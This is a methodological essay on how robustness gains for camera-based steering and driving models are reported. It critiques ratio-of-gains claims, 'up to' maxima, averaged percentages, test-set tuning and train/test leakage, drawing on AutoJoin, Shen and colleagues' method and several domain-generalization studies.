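The AutoJoin abstract claims an improvement in clean performance of "up to 300%". Accuracy cannot rise by 300% from 78% or 86%, so this too must be a ratio of gains. The largest such ratio is on SullyChen, where AutoJoin gains 3.27 points and Shen's method gains 1.16. AutoJoin's gain is 2.82 times as large, or 182% larger by the convention that produced the 168%. Villarreal and colleagues call it "three times the improvement" in the text, which they probably converted to 300%.

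| Clean images | Shen's gain | AutoJoin's gain | Ratio of gains | AutoJoin minus Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | 1.16 | 3.27 | 2.82 | +2.11 |
| A2D2 | 2.50 | 6.70 | 2.68 | +4.20 |
| Waymo | 2.94 | 3.08 | 1.05 | +0.14 |
| Honda | 4.20 | 3.59 | 0.85 | −0.61 |

The ratio of AutoJoin's gain to Shen's is largest on SullyChen because Shen's gain there is small. AutoJoin's lead in points is twice as large on A2D2 as on SullyChen. On Honda, Shen's method is ahead.

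A ratio is also unstable when its denominator is a small gain. Shen and colleagues report two clean gains for their method on SullyChen, 2.12 points in the comparison of methods and 1.46 in the comparison of datasets. Dividing AutoJoin's gain of 3.27 points by these would give ratios of 1.54 and 2.24. On A2D2, they report a clean gain of 5.98 points, compared with 2.50 in the rerun. Using their figure as the denominator would reduce the 168% improvement to 12%. These ratios are no better as estimates, because gains measured by different laboratories aren't fairly comparable. But they show how much the 168% depends on a denominator for which two teams' results differed by more than three points.

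The ratio of two methods' gains is misleading when the gain in the denominator is close to zero. AugMix scores 78.04% on clean A2D2 images, a gain of 0.04 points over the baseline, so AutoJoin's gain is about 168 times as large. AugMax, a related method, scores slightly below the baseline, which makes the ratio negative. AugMix and AugMax are both within a point of the baseline, and the difference in percentage points describes their results well enough.

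### The largest gain and the average gain

"Up to" introduces a maximum, which depends on how many results the writer can choose from. Shen and colleagues report two summaries for each test group, the average gain over all test cases and the largest gain in any one of them. They claim accuracy improvements of up to 97% on single corruptions, 87% on combined ones and 77% on unseen ones. All three figures are the largest gains on Audi. The average gain on single corruptions there is 48.50, half of the claimed 97%, and the largest gains on the other four training sets range from 43.51 to 67.35.

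If the Audi figures are in percentage points, as the SullyChen ones are, a gain of 97.57 requires a baseline of 2.43% or less. With six tolerances, at most about 15% of the baseline's predictions would have come within 75 degrees of the true angle. A model that always steered straight ahead would probably do much better, so the baseline would have failed completely in this test case. If the figure is instead a percentage of the baseline's score, accuracy roughly doubled from at most about 51%. Printing the two raw scores would have shown which reading is right.

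Among the individual scores for SullyChen, the largest gain occurs when the corruption shifts the green channel towards lighter values at full strength (α = 1). The mixing rule then sets every pixel's green value to 255, so the channel carries no information about the road.

| Green channel, lighter, SullyChen | α = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline MA (%) | 87.9 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 43.7 | 40.0 |
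| Shen's method, MA (%) | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 |
| Gain in points | 2.5 | 20.9 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 49.9 |

The gain grows twentyfold from left to right, entirely because the baseline gets much worse; the method's own accuracy hardly changes. Steering equally well without a green channel is a real achievement and might matter if a sensor failed. However, no weather or lighting produces such an image. The test condition also isn't new to the model, because α = 1 is one of the strengths that Shen's method can pick for training. Twelve of the 75 single-corruption cases are full-strength colour shifts like this one. Their average gain is 40.1 points, compared with 20.8 for the other 63 cases and 2.4 for the twelve weakest colour shifts.

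Maxima can also reverse a comparison between methods. The table gives the largest gain for Shen's method first and for AugMix second.

| Largest gain, Shen / AugMix | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | 49.76 / 40.27 | 33.15 / 26.81 | 33.87 / 28.70 |
| Audi | 97.57 / 81.89 | 87.56 / 75.49 | 77.22 / 73.06 |
| Honda10k | 43.51 / 40.64 | 28.13 / 25.97 | 16.93 / 22.23 |
| Honda100k | 67.35 / 63.85 | 65.10 / 68.95 | 51.90 / 61.68 |
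| Waymo | 46.85 / 45.40 | 21.34 / 22.95 | 56.98 / 57.65 |

Shen's method has the larger average in all fifteen cells, but AugMix has the larger maximum in five of them. Someone who ranked the methods by "up to" figures would therefore choose AugMix for unseen corruptions on three of the five training sets, even though Shen's method has higher average accuracy on all three.

Chance also raises the largest measured gain. Suppose an intervention had no effect, and each measured gain varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average over 75 independent cases would be close to zero, but the largest gain would typically be about 4.8 points. Adding more test cases makes the average more reliable but also tends to increase the largest gain.

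### Weak baselines and small denominators

If a baseline scores b%, the largest possible relative improvement over it is (100 − b) / b. The SullyChen baseline scores 86.19% on clean images and 38.50% on combined corruptions, so the largest possible improvements are 16% and 160% respectively. Researchers looking for a large percentage improvement are therefore more likely to find one where the comparison model performs badly.

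The choice of comparison method also affects the percentage. Villarreal and colleagues report AutoJoin's 64.67% on combined corruptions on SullyChen as a 20% accuracy increase over Shen's method. MaxUp, which trains on the most damaging of several altered copies of each image, is a stronger competitor in that test. It scores 61.72%, so AutoJoin's lead over it is 2.95 points, or 4.8%. On A2D2, comparing AutoJoin with MaxUp instead of Shen's method reduces the lead from 17% to 11%. Villarreal and colleagues had a reason to single out Shen's method, since MaxUp loses 7 points on clean SullyChen images, but the 20% still overstates the improvement over existing methods on combined corruptions.

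In newer planning papers, the percentage improvement also depends on which model is used for comparison. *GraphWorld* (2026) presents a planner that forecasts how a scene will develop. On turning manoeuvres in nuScenes, the planner has a collision rate of 0.72% at three seconds, compared with 0.98%, 0.85% and 0.79% for other models. These are reductions of 27%, 15% and 9%, or 2.6, 1.3 and 0.7 fewer collisions per thousand plans.

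Mean corruption error has the same problem because it divides a method's error under each corruption by the baseline's error, then averages the ratios. On SullyChen, Shen's method has nearly the same average error under blur (9.8%) as under shifts in green (9.6%), but the baseline's errors are 16.6% and 40.0%. The ratios are therefore 59% for blur and 24% for green, which makes the method appear more than twice as good at handling green shifts as blur.

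Here the effect makes the method look worse. The mCE computed from the individual scores is 37.5%, close to the 37.30% that Shen and colleagues report, whereas dividing the method's total error by the baseline's total error gives 30.8%. The mCE is higher because it gives blur and noise the same weight as the colour shifts, although the baseline was already good under blur and noise and the method removed the smallest share of errors there. Hendrycks and Dietterich's choice of AlexNet limits this problem because AlexNet does badly under every corruption. Its errors range from 56.5% under brightness changes to 92.3% under impulse noise, so one point of error counts at most 1.6 times as much under one corruption as under another. For Shen's baseline on SullyChen, the factor is 2.4.

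A variant called relative mCE first subtracts each model's clean error, so it measures only the error that corruption adds. This can greatly change the result. VGG-11, a later network than AlexNet, has a lower clean error (31.0% versus 43.5%), but its relative mCE in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results is 123.3%, which means that corruption adds more error to VGG-11 than to AlexNet. For single corruptions in the A2D2 rerun, Shen's method left 55% of the total error but only 10% of the error added by corruption.

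A percentage drop from a model's own clean score has a related weakness. *PriorEye* (2026) gives a planner stored visual information about the place it is driving through, and reports that severe mud on the sensors cuts the baseline's score by 53.2% and the new planner's by 32.5%. This is good evidence that the stored information reduces the damage, but it doesn't show which planner drives better in mud, because that also depends on each planner's clean score. For example, a planner that drops 32.5%, from 30 to 20.25, still ends up below one that drops 53.2%, from 50 to 23.4.

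### Averaging percentages

Averaging such percentages over datasets or models can also mislead, because it ignores their different baselines. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), a guide for computing researchers, compares the practice to averaging discounts in a shop. If a £100 coat is 10% off and a £10 hat is 50% off, the average discount is 30%, but the total bill falls by only 13.6%, from £110 to £95.

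The 36.4% mean recovery that Fang and colleagues report for their test-time adaptation method on nuScenes is an average of this kind. The table lists each planner's recovery next to the plain reduction in its path error, calculated from the same scores.

| Planner, strongest noise | Path error before and after (m) | Reduction (m) | Recovery | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 5.29 → 4.60 | 0.69 | 34.3% | 13.0% |
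| UniAD | 1.38 → 1.25 | 0.13 | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| SparseDrive | 1.50 → 1.40 | 0.10 | 26.5% | 6.7% |
| DistillDrive | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.04 | 18.2% | 5.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.03 | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.02 | 94.8% | 3.1% |
| Mean | | 0.17 | 36.4% | 6.9% |

CoIRL-AD has the smallest error reduction in metres but by far the largest percentage recovery. It had only about 2 centimetres of added error to remove, so a one-centimetre difference changes its recovery by around 50 percentage points, compared with half a point for ST-P3. The mean recovery weights both planners equally. The fog test shows the same pattern: CoIRL-AD recovered 91.1% from a one-centimetre improvement, while ST-P3 recovered 79.9% from an improvement of 1.99 metres. A fair summary of the noise test would be that adaptation reduced path error by about 7% on average, and by 13 centimetres or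 less for every planner except ST-P3.

When error ratios are averaged across datasets, which method looks better can depend on which one is used as the reference. On SullyChen, Honda and Waymo, AutoJoin's mean absolute error (MAE) on combined corruptions is 11.21, 14.56 and 26.42, compared with 16.27, 13.20 and 20.28 for Shen's method. Dividing AutoJoin's errors by Shen's and averaging the three ratios gives 1.03, so AutoJoin looks 3% worse. Dividing Shen's errors by AutoJoin's gives an average of 1.04, so Shen's method looks 4% worse.

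The geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, avoids this. On the same three datasets, AutoJoin's geometric mean error is 0.997 times Shen's, and swapping the reference inverts that ratio. With A2D2 included, AutoJoin is ahead under all of these formulas, by 13% under the geometric mean. Nematallah (2026) explains why the choice of reference doesn't matter in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, a guide to summarising computer benchmarks. The geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the reference cancels when one compares two systems. He concludes that dividing by a baseline is "unnecessary at best" for ranking systems.

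Which mean to use is still disputed. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), a re-analysis of language-model leaderboards, recommends the geometric mean for scores divided by a reference and the harmonic mean for rates, and calls the arithmetic mean the worst choice for rates. Nematallah instead starts from the quantity the reader wants to maximise or minimise. If equal relative changes matter equally on every test, the geometric mean is right. If equal absolute changes matter equally, the arithmetic mean is right for a measure proportional to that quantity, and the harmonic mean for one inversely proportional to it.

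His approach suits driving better. Accuracy resembles his example of a cache's hit ratio, the share of requests that a computer's fast memory can serve. An arithmetic mean of hit ratios weighted by the number of requests gives the true overall share, and MA weighted by the number of images does the same for accuracy. For an operator who wants fewer collisions across a fleet, the right summary is an arithmetic mean of collision rates weighted by each city's share of the driving, because absolute numbers matter. The geometric mean is more useful where units differ, as with steering angles on SullyChen and scaled turning rates on Waymo. However, it can't handle negative gains, and a single test with zero collisions makes it zero.

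### Two metrics, two percentages

The size of a percentage improvement depends on the metric, even when the predictions are the same. *RoCA* (2025) adds a term to a planner's training loss to help the planner generalize to new conditions. In its tests under motion blur, the added term reduces the planner's collision rate by 44%, from 0.369% to 0.208%, but its average path error by only 8%, from 0.729 to 0.671 metres.

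The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. In the low-light test, the researchers retrained the baseline planner on dark images with the correct paths supplied. Its path error fell by 5%, from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, while its collision rate rose by 57%, from 0.145% to 0.228%. If only path error were reported, this would look like a robustness gain. Collisions don't always show the larger percentage change. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), another planning paper, claims average reductions under corruption of 50% in path error and 31% in collisions.

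Mixing metrics within one claim is harder to notice. The AutoJoin abstract reports improvements of "up to 300%" on clean images and "up to the 40% range" on corrupted ones. The first figure is a ratio of gains in MA, while the second appears to be a reduction in MAE, since the paper's largest reductions are 43% and 44%. Those two reductions also have different baselines, Shen's method on A2D2 for the 43% and AugMix on Honda for the 44%. Measured by the reduction in MAE relative to Shen's method, the improvement on clean images is "up to 12%" instead of "up to 300%", and AutoJoin's error on clean Honda images is 20% higher than Shen's.

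### When a relative figure is the better one

Point differences can also mislead, mostly by making important changes look trivial. In the *RoCA* test under motion blur, the collision rate fell by 0.161 percentage points. At the same rates, a million plans would result in about 2,080 collisions instead of 3,690, and describing this as "44% fewer collisions" makes the change much clearer. Relative error reduction is the natural measure for rare failures because drivers and regulators care about the failures, while nearly all of the data are successes.

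Relative figures also allow comparisons between scales. An MAE improvement of 2 on Waymo's scaled turning rates isn't comparable to an improvement of 2 degrees on SullyChen, but a 10% reduction on each can at least be compared. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for the difficulty of each corruption for a similar reason.

These advantages depend on three conditions that a reader can check. The metric needs a meaningful zero, such as no collisions or no steering error. The reference model should be competent and trained with the same care as the new model. The denominator must be large compared with the variation between repeated runs, and for rare events it must contain enough events. In a test of 1,000 plans, the *RoCA* rates amount to about four collisions against two, so a single different outcome would change the 44% figure substantially. Confidence intervals can express this uncertainty.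 When the ratio of gains is large, its denominator is almost always too small to meet the third condition, so there is little reason to use it.

### What to print beside a percentage

Papers should report both raw scores first, because readers can derive all the other measures from them. Villarreal and colleagues rightly chose to print MA for every method because Shen's average and largest gains "only show performance improvement". Without those scores, readers could not have worked out where the 168% came from. Raw scores also let readers catch plain mistakes. Villarreal and colleagues report an 8% reduction in MAE relative to Shen's method for unseen corruptions on A2D2, but the scores, 9.99 and 8.23, give a reduction of 18%.

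A report that gives a maximum improvement should also give the average over all test cases, and any average should be accompanied by the result on the worst dataset. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests object detectors on KITTI and a second dataset called ONCE, handles the worst dataset well. It reports better precision on corrupted data for all six combinations of detector and object type on KITTI and for five of six on ONCE. It also identifies the exception, one detector's score for pedestrians, which fell from 4.19 to 3.87. That is a loss of 0.32 points, or 7.6%, and giving both scores keeps either figure from misleading readers. The paper also reports precision on clean data, which shows whether the gain in robustness lowered precision in ordinary conditions.

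The table lists these numbers for AutoJoin in four rows. "Worst" means the dataset where AutoJoin does worst compared with Shen's method, and the averages weight all four datasets equally.

| MA (%) | Baseline | Shen's method | AutoJoin | AutoJoin minus Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, average | 79.72 | 82.42 | 83.88 | +1.46 |
| Clean, worst (Honda) | 92.87 | 97.07 | 96.46 | −0.61 |
| Combined, average | 45.56 | 63.34 | 68.31 | +4.97 |
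| Combined, worst (Waymo) | 45.66 | 61.67 | 58.74 | −2.93 |

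## Settings chosen on one dataset and changed on the next

Raw scores on four datasets don't show how the researchers chose the settings. If they adjusted the method on each dataset until it did well there, four good results support the retraining claim but not the settings claim, which requires the same settings to work on each new dataset.

### Where tuning enters

Loss weights are the easiest settings to spot because papers usually print them. Corruption strengths get less attention. Villarreal and colleagues took AutoJoin's maximum strength from Shen and colleagues, whose five strengths also define the single-corruption test images. AutoJoin and Shen and colleagues' method therefore both train on the range of corruption strengths used in the test. AugMix doesn't have this advantage because it uses its own alterations.

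Whether a model shows a gain can depend on when researchers stop training it. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), one model scored 1.03 points below plain training when the researchers chose its stopping point using validation data from the training domains. But it scored 2.80 points above plain training when they chose the point in the same run that did best on the test domain. The choice of variant is the hardest for readers to detect, because researchers needn't report the variants they tried and dropped.

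How much any of this weakens a result depends on which data decided the settings.

| Settings on the new dataset | Data that decided them | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | the tuning dataset only | the method works there without adjustment |
| Retuned | validation images from the new dataset | the method works there after adjustment |
| Chosen on test results | the new dataset's test images | some setting works, and the score is probably too high |

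*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), an image-classification paper, is an example of the first row. It uses two loss weights chosen on one dataset for all the others, although it says retuning would probably bring small gains on some. Researchers call the third row "oracle" selection, because in real use nobody has the test labels in advance.

### Which data chose AutoJoin's settings

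Villarreal and colleagues trained AutoJoin with steering weighted ten to one over image repair, but reversed the weighting on Waymo "for better performance". They report no Waymo result with the weights they used on the other three datasets. Training one more model would have shown how much difference the reversal made.

The closest published comparison uses versions of AutoJoin with a third loss term at a weight of 1. Averaged over the four test groups, the steering-heavy weights give higher mean accuracy (MA), by 2.8 points on SullyChen and 3.1 on Honda, and the two settings are level on A2D2. On Waymo they are also within a quarter of a point in MA, but the mean absolute error (MAE) on combined corruptions is 35.88 with the steering-heavy weights and 23.15 with the repair-heavy ones. Reversing the weights on Waymo therefore seems to prevent large errors more than it improves typical predictions.

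The paper mentions no validation images and justifies several design decisions with scores on the test groups. Test results therefore probably influenced the settings, including the decision to introduce the AutoJoin-Fuse variant for Waymo. But Villarreal and colleagues didn't just pick the best result on each dataset. They trained every model for 500 epochs, so they couldn't choose a favourable stopping point for each one. They also kept the original maximum strength on A2D2, although raising it by 30% gave slightly higher MA in three of the four test groups.

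The clearest case of restraint is on Honda, where Villarreal and colleagues report the lower of two scores on combined corruptions as their main result. AutoJoin guarantees that training uses all 15 corruptions equally often. One variant instead chooses at random whether each colour shift goes lighter or darker, so the model almost certainly still sees all 15, but not equally often. On SullyChen, the guarantee adds 1.2 to 2.4 points on clean, single and unseen images and lowers the score on combined ones by 1.6. On Honda, dropping it raises combined MA from 70.70% to 75.16%, with small gains on clean and single images and a loss of 0.23 points on unseen ones. The 4.46-point gain is suspiciously large for such a slight change and may be mostly chance, since each figure appears to come from one training run.

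### A loss term that helps only on Waymo

With weights of (1, 1, 10), the third loss term, which penalizes steering errors on the decoder's rebuilt image, counts ten times as much as either of the other two. The effect on clean images depends heavily on the dataset.

| Clean images, MA (%) | AutoJoin | With the heavy third term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | 89.46 | 81.34 | −8.12 |
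| A2D2 | 84.70 | 83.01 | −1.69 |
| Honda | 96.46 | 51.30 | −45.16 |
| Waymo | 64.91 | 67.70 | +2.79 |

This term helped on Waymo but hurt on Honda, so a team using only one of these datasets would have kept or dropped it depending on which one it used. Villarreal and colleagues left it out for every dataset. They suggest that the rebuilt images lose information the network needs for steering, and that on Waymo the model benefits from learning the underlying structure of the images.

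The network may instead return the same value for every Waymo image. That would explain its identical scores on clean, combined and unseen images (18.00 in MAE), but this is an inference, because the paper doesn't include individual predictions. MA on single corruptions is 1.02 points lower, which doesn't quite fit. But the difference totals only 76.5 points over 75 test cases, and could come from two or three extreme colour shifts that push a nearly constant network to a different value.

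A constant prediction is also perfectly robust by any measure based on the drop in performance from clean to corrupted images, because corruption doesn't change the prediction. Every dataset therefore needs a constant-prediction baseline. For MAE, the constant is the median steering value in the training data. For MA, it is the value that meets the most tolerances in the training data.

Each dataset needs its own baseline because the baseline depends on the mix of bends and straight road. An MA of 65% could be excellent on a mountain road but worthless on a motorway. If 18.00 really is the MAE of a constant prediction on Waymo, then on clean images Shen's method (18.01) and AutoJoin (18.02) do no better than a model that ignores the camera, and AutoJoin-Fuse (17.60) has an error about 2% lower than the constant's. On Honda, the scores with the heavy third term vary from 42.71 to 51.30% between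 test groups, so that network isn't returning a constant, but it is unknown whether it beats one.

### Leave-one-dataset-out tuning

With several datasets available, researchers can test the settings claim without collecting new data. They let each dataset take a turn as the held-out one:

1. List the candidate settings and fix the score that will decide between them.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Train a model with every candidate on each remaining dataset, and score it on that dataset's validation images.
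4. Average each candidate's scores over those datasets and keep the candidate with the highest average.
5. Train with that candidate on the dataset set aside, change nothing, and test the model once beside a baseline.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every dataset has been the one set aside.

In symbols, if V_j(c) is the validation score of candidate c on dataset j, the choice for held-out dataset d among four is

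c*_d = the c that maximizes (1/3) × Σ V_j(c), summed over the three datasets j ≠ d.

The gain on d is the test score of c*_d minus the baseline's. With four candidates and four datasets, the procedure needs 16 trained models and four baselines, because each model can be used in several rounds.

Villarreal and colleagues published results for such a set of 16. It covers AutoJoin, the variant without the guarantee, a variant with Shen's five fixed strengths, and one with both changes. The table applies the procedure to these results, with MA averaged equally over the four test groups. The example has to use test scores in place of validation scores, and the Waymo results still use the reversed loss weights, so it is an illustration and not a clean test.

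| Held-out dataset | AutoJoin | No guarantee | Fixed strengths | Both changes | Choice of the other three | Points below the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | 80.72 | 79.79 | 80.37 | 77.53 | No guarantee | 0.93 |
| A2D2 | 81.96 | 80.94 | 80.79 | 81.05 | No guarantee | 1.02 |
| Honda | 88.42 | 89.70 | 87.90 | 87.10 | AutoJoin | 1.28 |
| Waymo | 62.92 | 62.95 | 61.24 | 61.68 | AutoJoin | 0.03 |

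When SullyChen is held out, for example, the variant without the guarantee averages 77.86% on the other three datasets and AutoJoin averages 77.76%, so the procedure selects the variant, even though AutoJoin is better on SullyChen itself.

The procedure misses the best variant all four times, but this is less serious than it looks. AutoJoin and the variant without the guarantee are nearly tied over all four datasets, at 78.50 and 78.34%, so setting aside a dataset that favours one can put the other ahead. Chance could also produce shortfalls of this size. If four variants were equally good and each result had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the four would beat one picked in advance by about 1 point on average, compared with the average shortfall of 0.82 points here.

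Choosing the best variant on each dataset gives an average gain of 15.6 points over a baseline trained only on clean images. Leave-one-dataset-out tuning gives 14.7, so the gain clearly doesn't depend on picking the right variant. AutoJoin's average lead over Shen's method shrinks by a larger proportion, from 3.2 points to 2.4. Favourable tuning therefore matters more in a comparison between two robustness interventions than in a comparison with a plain baseline.

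### What selection does to a gain

Model selection became its own research subject in domain generalization, which studies models trained on several kinds of data (domains) and tested on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings per method and test domain, and chose among them in three ways: by evaluating them on held-back images from the training domains, on each training domain left out in turn, or on images from the test domain.

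Plain training averaged 67.0, 63.8 and 68.9% respectively, and no method beat it by more than a point under the same selection rule. Comparing results from different selection rules can exaggerate a gain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same prediction rule in every domain, averaged 66.0% with selection on the training domains and 69.2% with oracle selection. Comparing IRM's 69.2% with plain training's 67.0% would suggest a gain of 2.2 points, but plain training averaged 68.9% with oracle selection, so the gain under the same rule is 0.3 points.

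Even that 0.3-point gain comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. On this dataset, IRM beats plain training by 11.7 points with oracle selection but trails it by 0.2 points with selection on the training domains. Without Colored MNIST, IRM trails plain training by 1.8 points under oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers should label oracle results as such.

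The same problem occurs with street scenes. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) re-implemented five methods that use unlabelled images to adapt object detectors to new conditions, such as from clear streets to the same streets in simulated fog. It scored detectors by AP50, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. Earlier papers had used stronger image alterations and averaged weights for their new methods but not for the baseline. Adding both to the baseline raised its score in fog by 7.2 points, even though it was trained without foggy images.

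Settings that papers often leave out had larger effects than some of the methods. Changing how strongly the software altered the unlabelled images raised AP50 from 52.6 to 64.3. Training the network to produce similar features for clear and foggy images, a central idea in this field, added 2.6 points on its own and 0.2 when combined with another adaptation technique. When Kay and colleagues then gave every method the same settings on three benchmarks, the ranking of methods still changed between benchmarks. In adapting from video-game images to real streets, all five earlier methods scored below the improved baseline.

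Even this careful comparison used labelled images from the new conditions to choose models and settings. Kay and colleagues say all earlier work in the field did the same, and they call validation "the elephant in the room". They regard their own results as an upper bound.

### Choosing settings without the new dataset

A rule for choosing settings can work well on the datasets used to develop it and still fail on new ones. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this for image classifiers. The rule kept the 16 of 64 candidate settings with the best validation accuracy on the combined training domains, then chose the one with the highest and steadiest accuracy when each training domain was held out in turn. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and froze it before testing it on two others, one of wildlife photographs and one of car interiors.

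Compared with ordinary validation, the frozen rule raised accuracy by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine, although the setting it chose had the better steadiness score on all 14. So a setting that holds up across the known domains may be no better in an unknown one. One possible reason is that the new domain differs from the known ones in ways that they don't differ from each other. Another is that leaving out a domain shrinks the training data, so the procedure tunes a slightly different model from the final one.

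Zaveri also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on all four datasets, choosing among ten selection rules instead of among settings. The effects on the held-out datasets were −1.857, 0.204, 0.205 and −0.251 points, an average loss of 0.425. Leave-one-dataset-out tuning is therefore a good test of whether settings transfer, but there is little reason to expect it to find better settings than ordinary validation.

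Unlabelled images from the new dataset can also be used to choose settings. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects models by the nuclear norm of their predictions, which is high when a classifier is confident and uses all its classes. The paper reports higher accuracy than rival methods whose models were selected with test labels. A steering network outputs one number instead of classes, so it would need a different score.

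### How much test-set tuning matters

The damage from tuning on test images can be small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and chose settings once on validation data and once on test data. Test-set tuning raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small language benchmark. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it did not raise accuracy at all, almost always because validation and test data led to the same setting. The ranking of models hardly changed as long as all of them were tuned the same way.

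This is a fair defence of AutoJoin's large gains over the baseline, which selection alone could not plausibly explain, but it applies less well to narrow leads. Fregonara and colleagues drew validation and test data from the same pool, so a setting that suited one usually suited the other. Under a real change of domain, on Colored MNIST, oracle selection helped IRM by 11.9 points more than it helped plain training. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only 30 random settings per run and no regression tasks, such as steering, and they warn that a test-tuned model has an unfair advantage over a validation-tuned one. Villarreal and colleagues report reversed weights and a new variant for AutoJoin on Waymo, but no comparable adjustment of Shen's method or AugMix.

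Using one setting for several datasets limits the gain from choosing it on test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measured this leakage as the extra accuracy from oracle selection and found that it shrank as the number of test domains grew, since one setting can't fit the peculiarities of all of them. By that reasoning, AutoJoin's results on the three datasets with shared weights deserve more trust than its Waymo result.

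### When retuning is legitimate

Some researchers disagree that settings should stay fixed across datasets. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results selected on test-domain data and argues that this is more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on some data from the new domain. The argument is strong for steering, because a company entering a new city can send out a car with a human driver and collect labelled images within a day. A test that forbids adjusting two loss weights would therefore impose a restriction that the company doesn't face.

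Choosing settings for a new dataset can take little labelled data. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026), a medical-imaging paper, cites a study in which researchers labelled 300 samples from the new domain solely to choose settings. The images used for this can't also be used to compute the final score. In driving, the two sets should come from separate drives, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The baseline and rival methods should get the same number of tuning attempts as the new method, and the results should include the effort spent on the search.

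Retuning is harder to justify when the new condition arrives without warning. A company can't tune on the year's first snowfall in advance, and a test on "unseen" corruptions loses its purpose if researchers use its scores to choose the training strengths. In those cases, the result with frozen settings is the relevant one. Where local tuning is possible, publishing both the frozen and the retuned scores shows an operator how much a day of data collection would improve performance.

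## New frames, new places and new cities within one dataset

If the test images nearly repeat the training images, even a carefully tuned model can score well by relying on memorized training images, so its score is weak evidence about new roads. This is leakage, meaning that information about the test data reaches the model through its training data. In driving datasets, it usually comes from neighbouring frames of one recording or from several drives along the same street. A gain that disappears once researchers remove these overlaps is unlikely to hold on another dataset.

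### Random splits of video frames

The A2D2 images that Shen and colleagues used come from about 15,000 frames recorded at 30 frames per second, or roughly eight minutes of driving. They kept every other frame, partly to make neighbours less alike, and divided the remaining 7,500 or so at random into training, validation and test images in a ratio of about 20:1:2. At 50 km/h a car moves 0.9 metres between two frames at this rate. Since 20 of every 23 frames go into training, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is a training frame is

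1 − (3/23)² ≈ 98%.

Nearly every test image therefore closely resembles a training image taken a fifteenth of a second earlier or later, with almost the same steering angle.

Shen and colleagues split SullyChen and Honda in the same way, but kept only five frames per second from SullyChen and one from Honda. At the same speed, consecutive frames are then 2.8 metres apart in SullyChen and 14 metres apart in Honda. For Waymo, they used the dataset's own training and test folders.

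Leakage of this kind should raise the scores of both the baseline and the robust model, but on corrupted images it probably doesn't cancel out fully in the gain. The baseline was trained only on the clean version of a test image's neighbour, whereas the robust model may have been trained on that neighbour with the same corruption at the same strength. Unlike the baseline, the robust model could then reproduce the angle it learned from a nearly identical picture.

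The published gains don't show whether this happened. The average gain on single corruptions was highest on Audi's A2D2, then SullyChen, then the smaller Honda set, so it fell as the distance between frames grew. But this is weak evidence because the three datasets differ in many other ways, and in the rerun by Villarreal and colleagues the gain was slightly smaller on A2D2 than on SullyChen. Shen and colleagues report no result for a split by drive, so the size of any inflation is unknown. To measure it, someone could cut the recordings into blocks of about a minute, put each whole block on one side of the split, drop the frames at the borders and retrain both models.

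Planning researchers usually split data by whole drives. *S2Planner* (2026), for instance, requires this of anyone who builds a validation set from NAVSIM's training data. Splitting this way keeps near-identical frames from appearing in both sets, but two separate drives can still follow the same street.

### Map prediction on familiar streets

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how often validation and test samples lie close to training samples in nuScenes and in Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 85% of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2 the shares are 45% and 42%. The original splits in both datasets separate recordings by time, which is reasonable for detecting other cars, since those have moved on by the next drive, but the road is still in the same place.

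Lilja and colleagues studied online mapping, in which a model predicts the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from its current sensor data. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when predicted lines lie closer to the true ones. They drew new splits, some testing on streets not seen in training but in the same cities and others holding out whole cities or districts, and retrained existing models on them. The table shows the results for one of these models, MapTRv2.

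| MapTRv2, mAP | Original split | New streets, same cities | New cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, almost all of the loss already appears when the model is tested on new places in the same city. The test scenes differ between columns, so the differences aren't exact, but a fall of 46.5 points is too large for harder scenes alone to explain. One model trained on the original split also drew a side road that was hidden in every camera image.

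The ranking of the mapping models stayed largely the same, but individual improvements held up less well. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its mAP by up to 24.9 points on the original split and by at most 0.7 on new streets. A team using only the original split would have credited denser data with a large gain that came almost entirely from the overlap between training and test streets.

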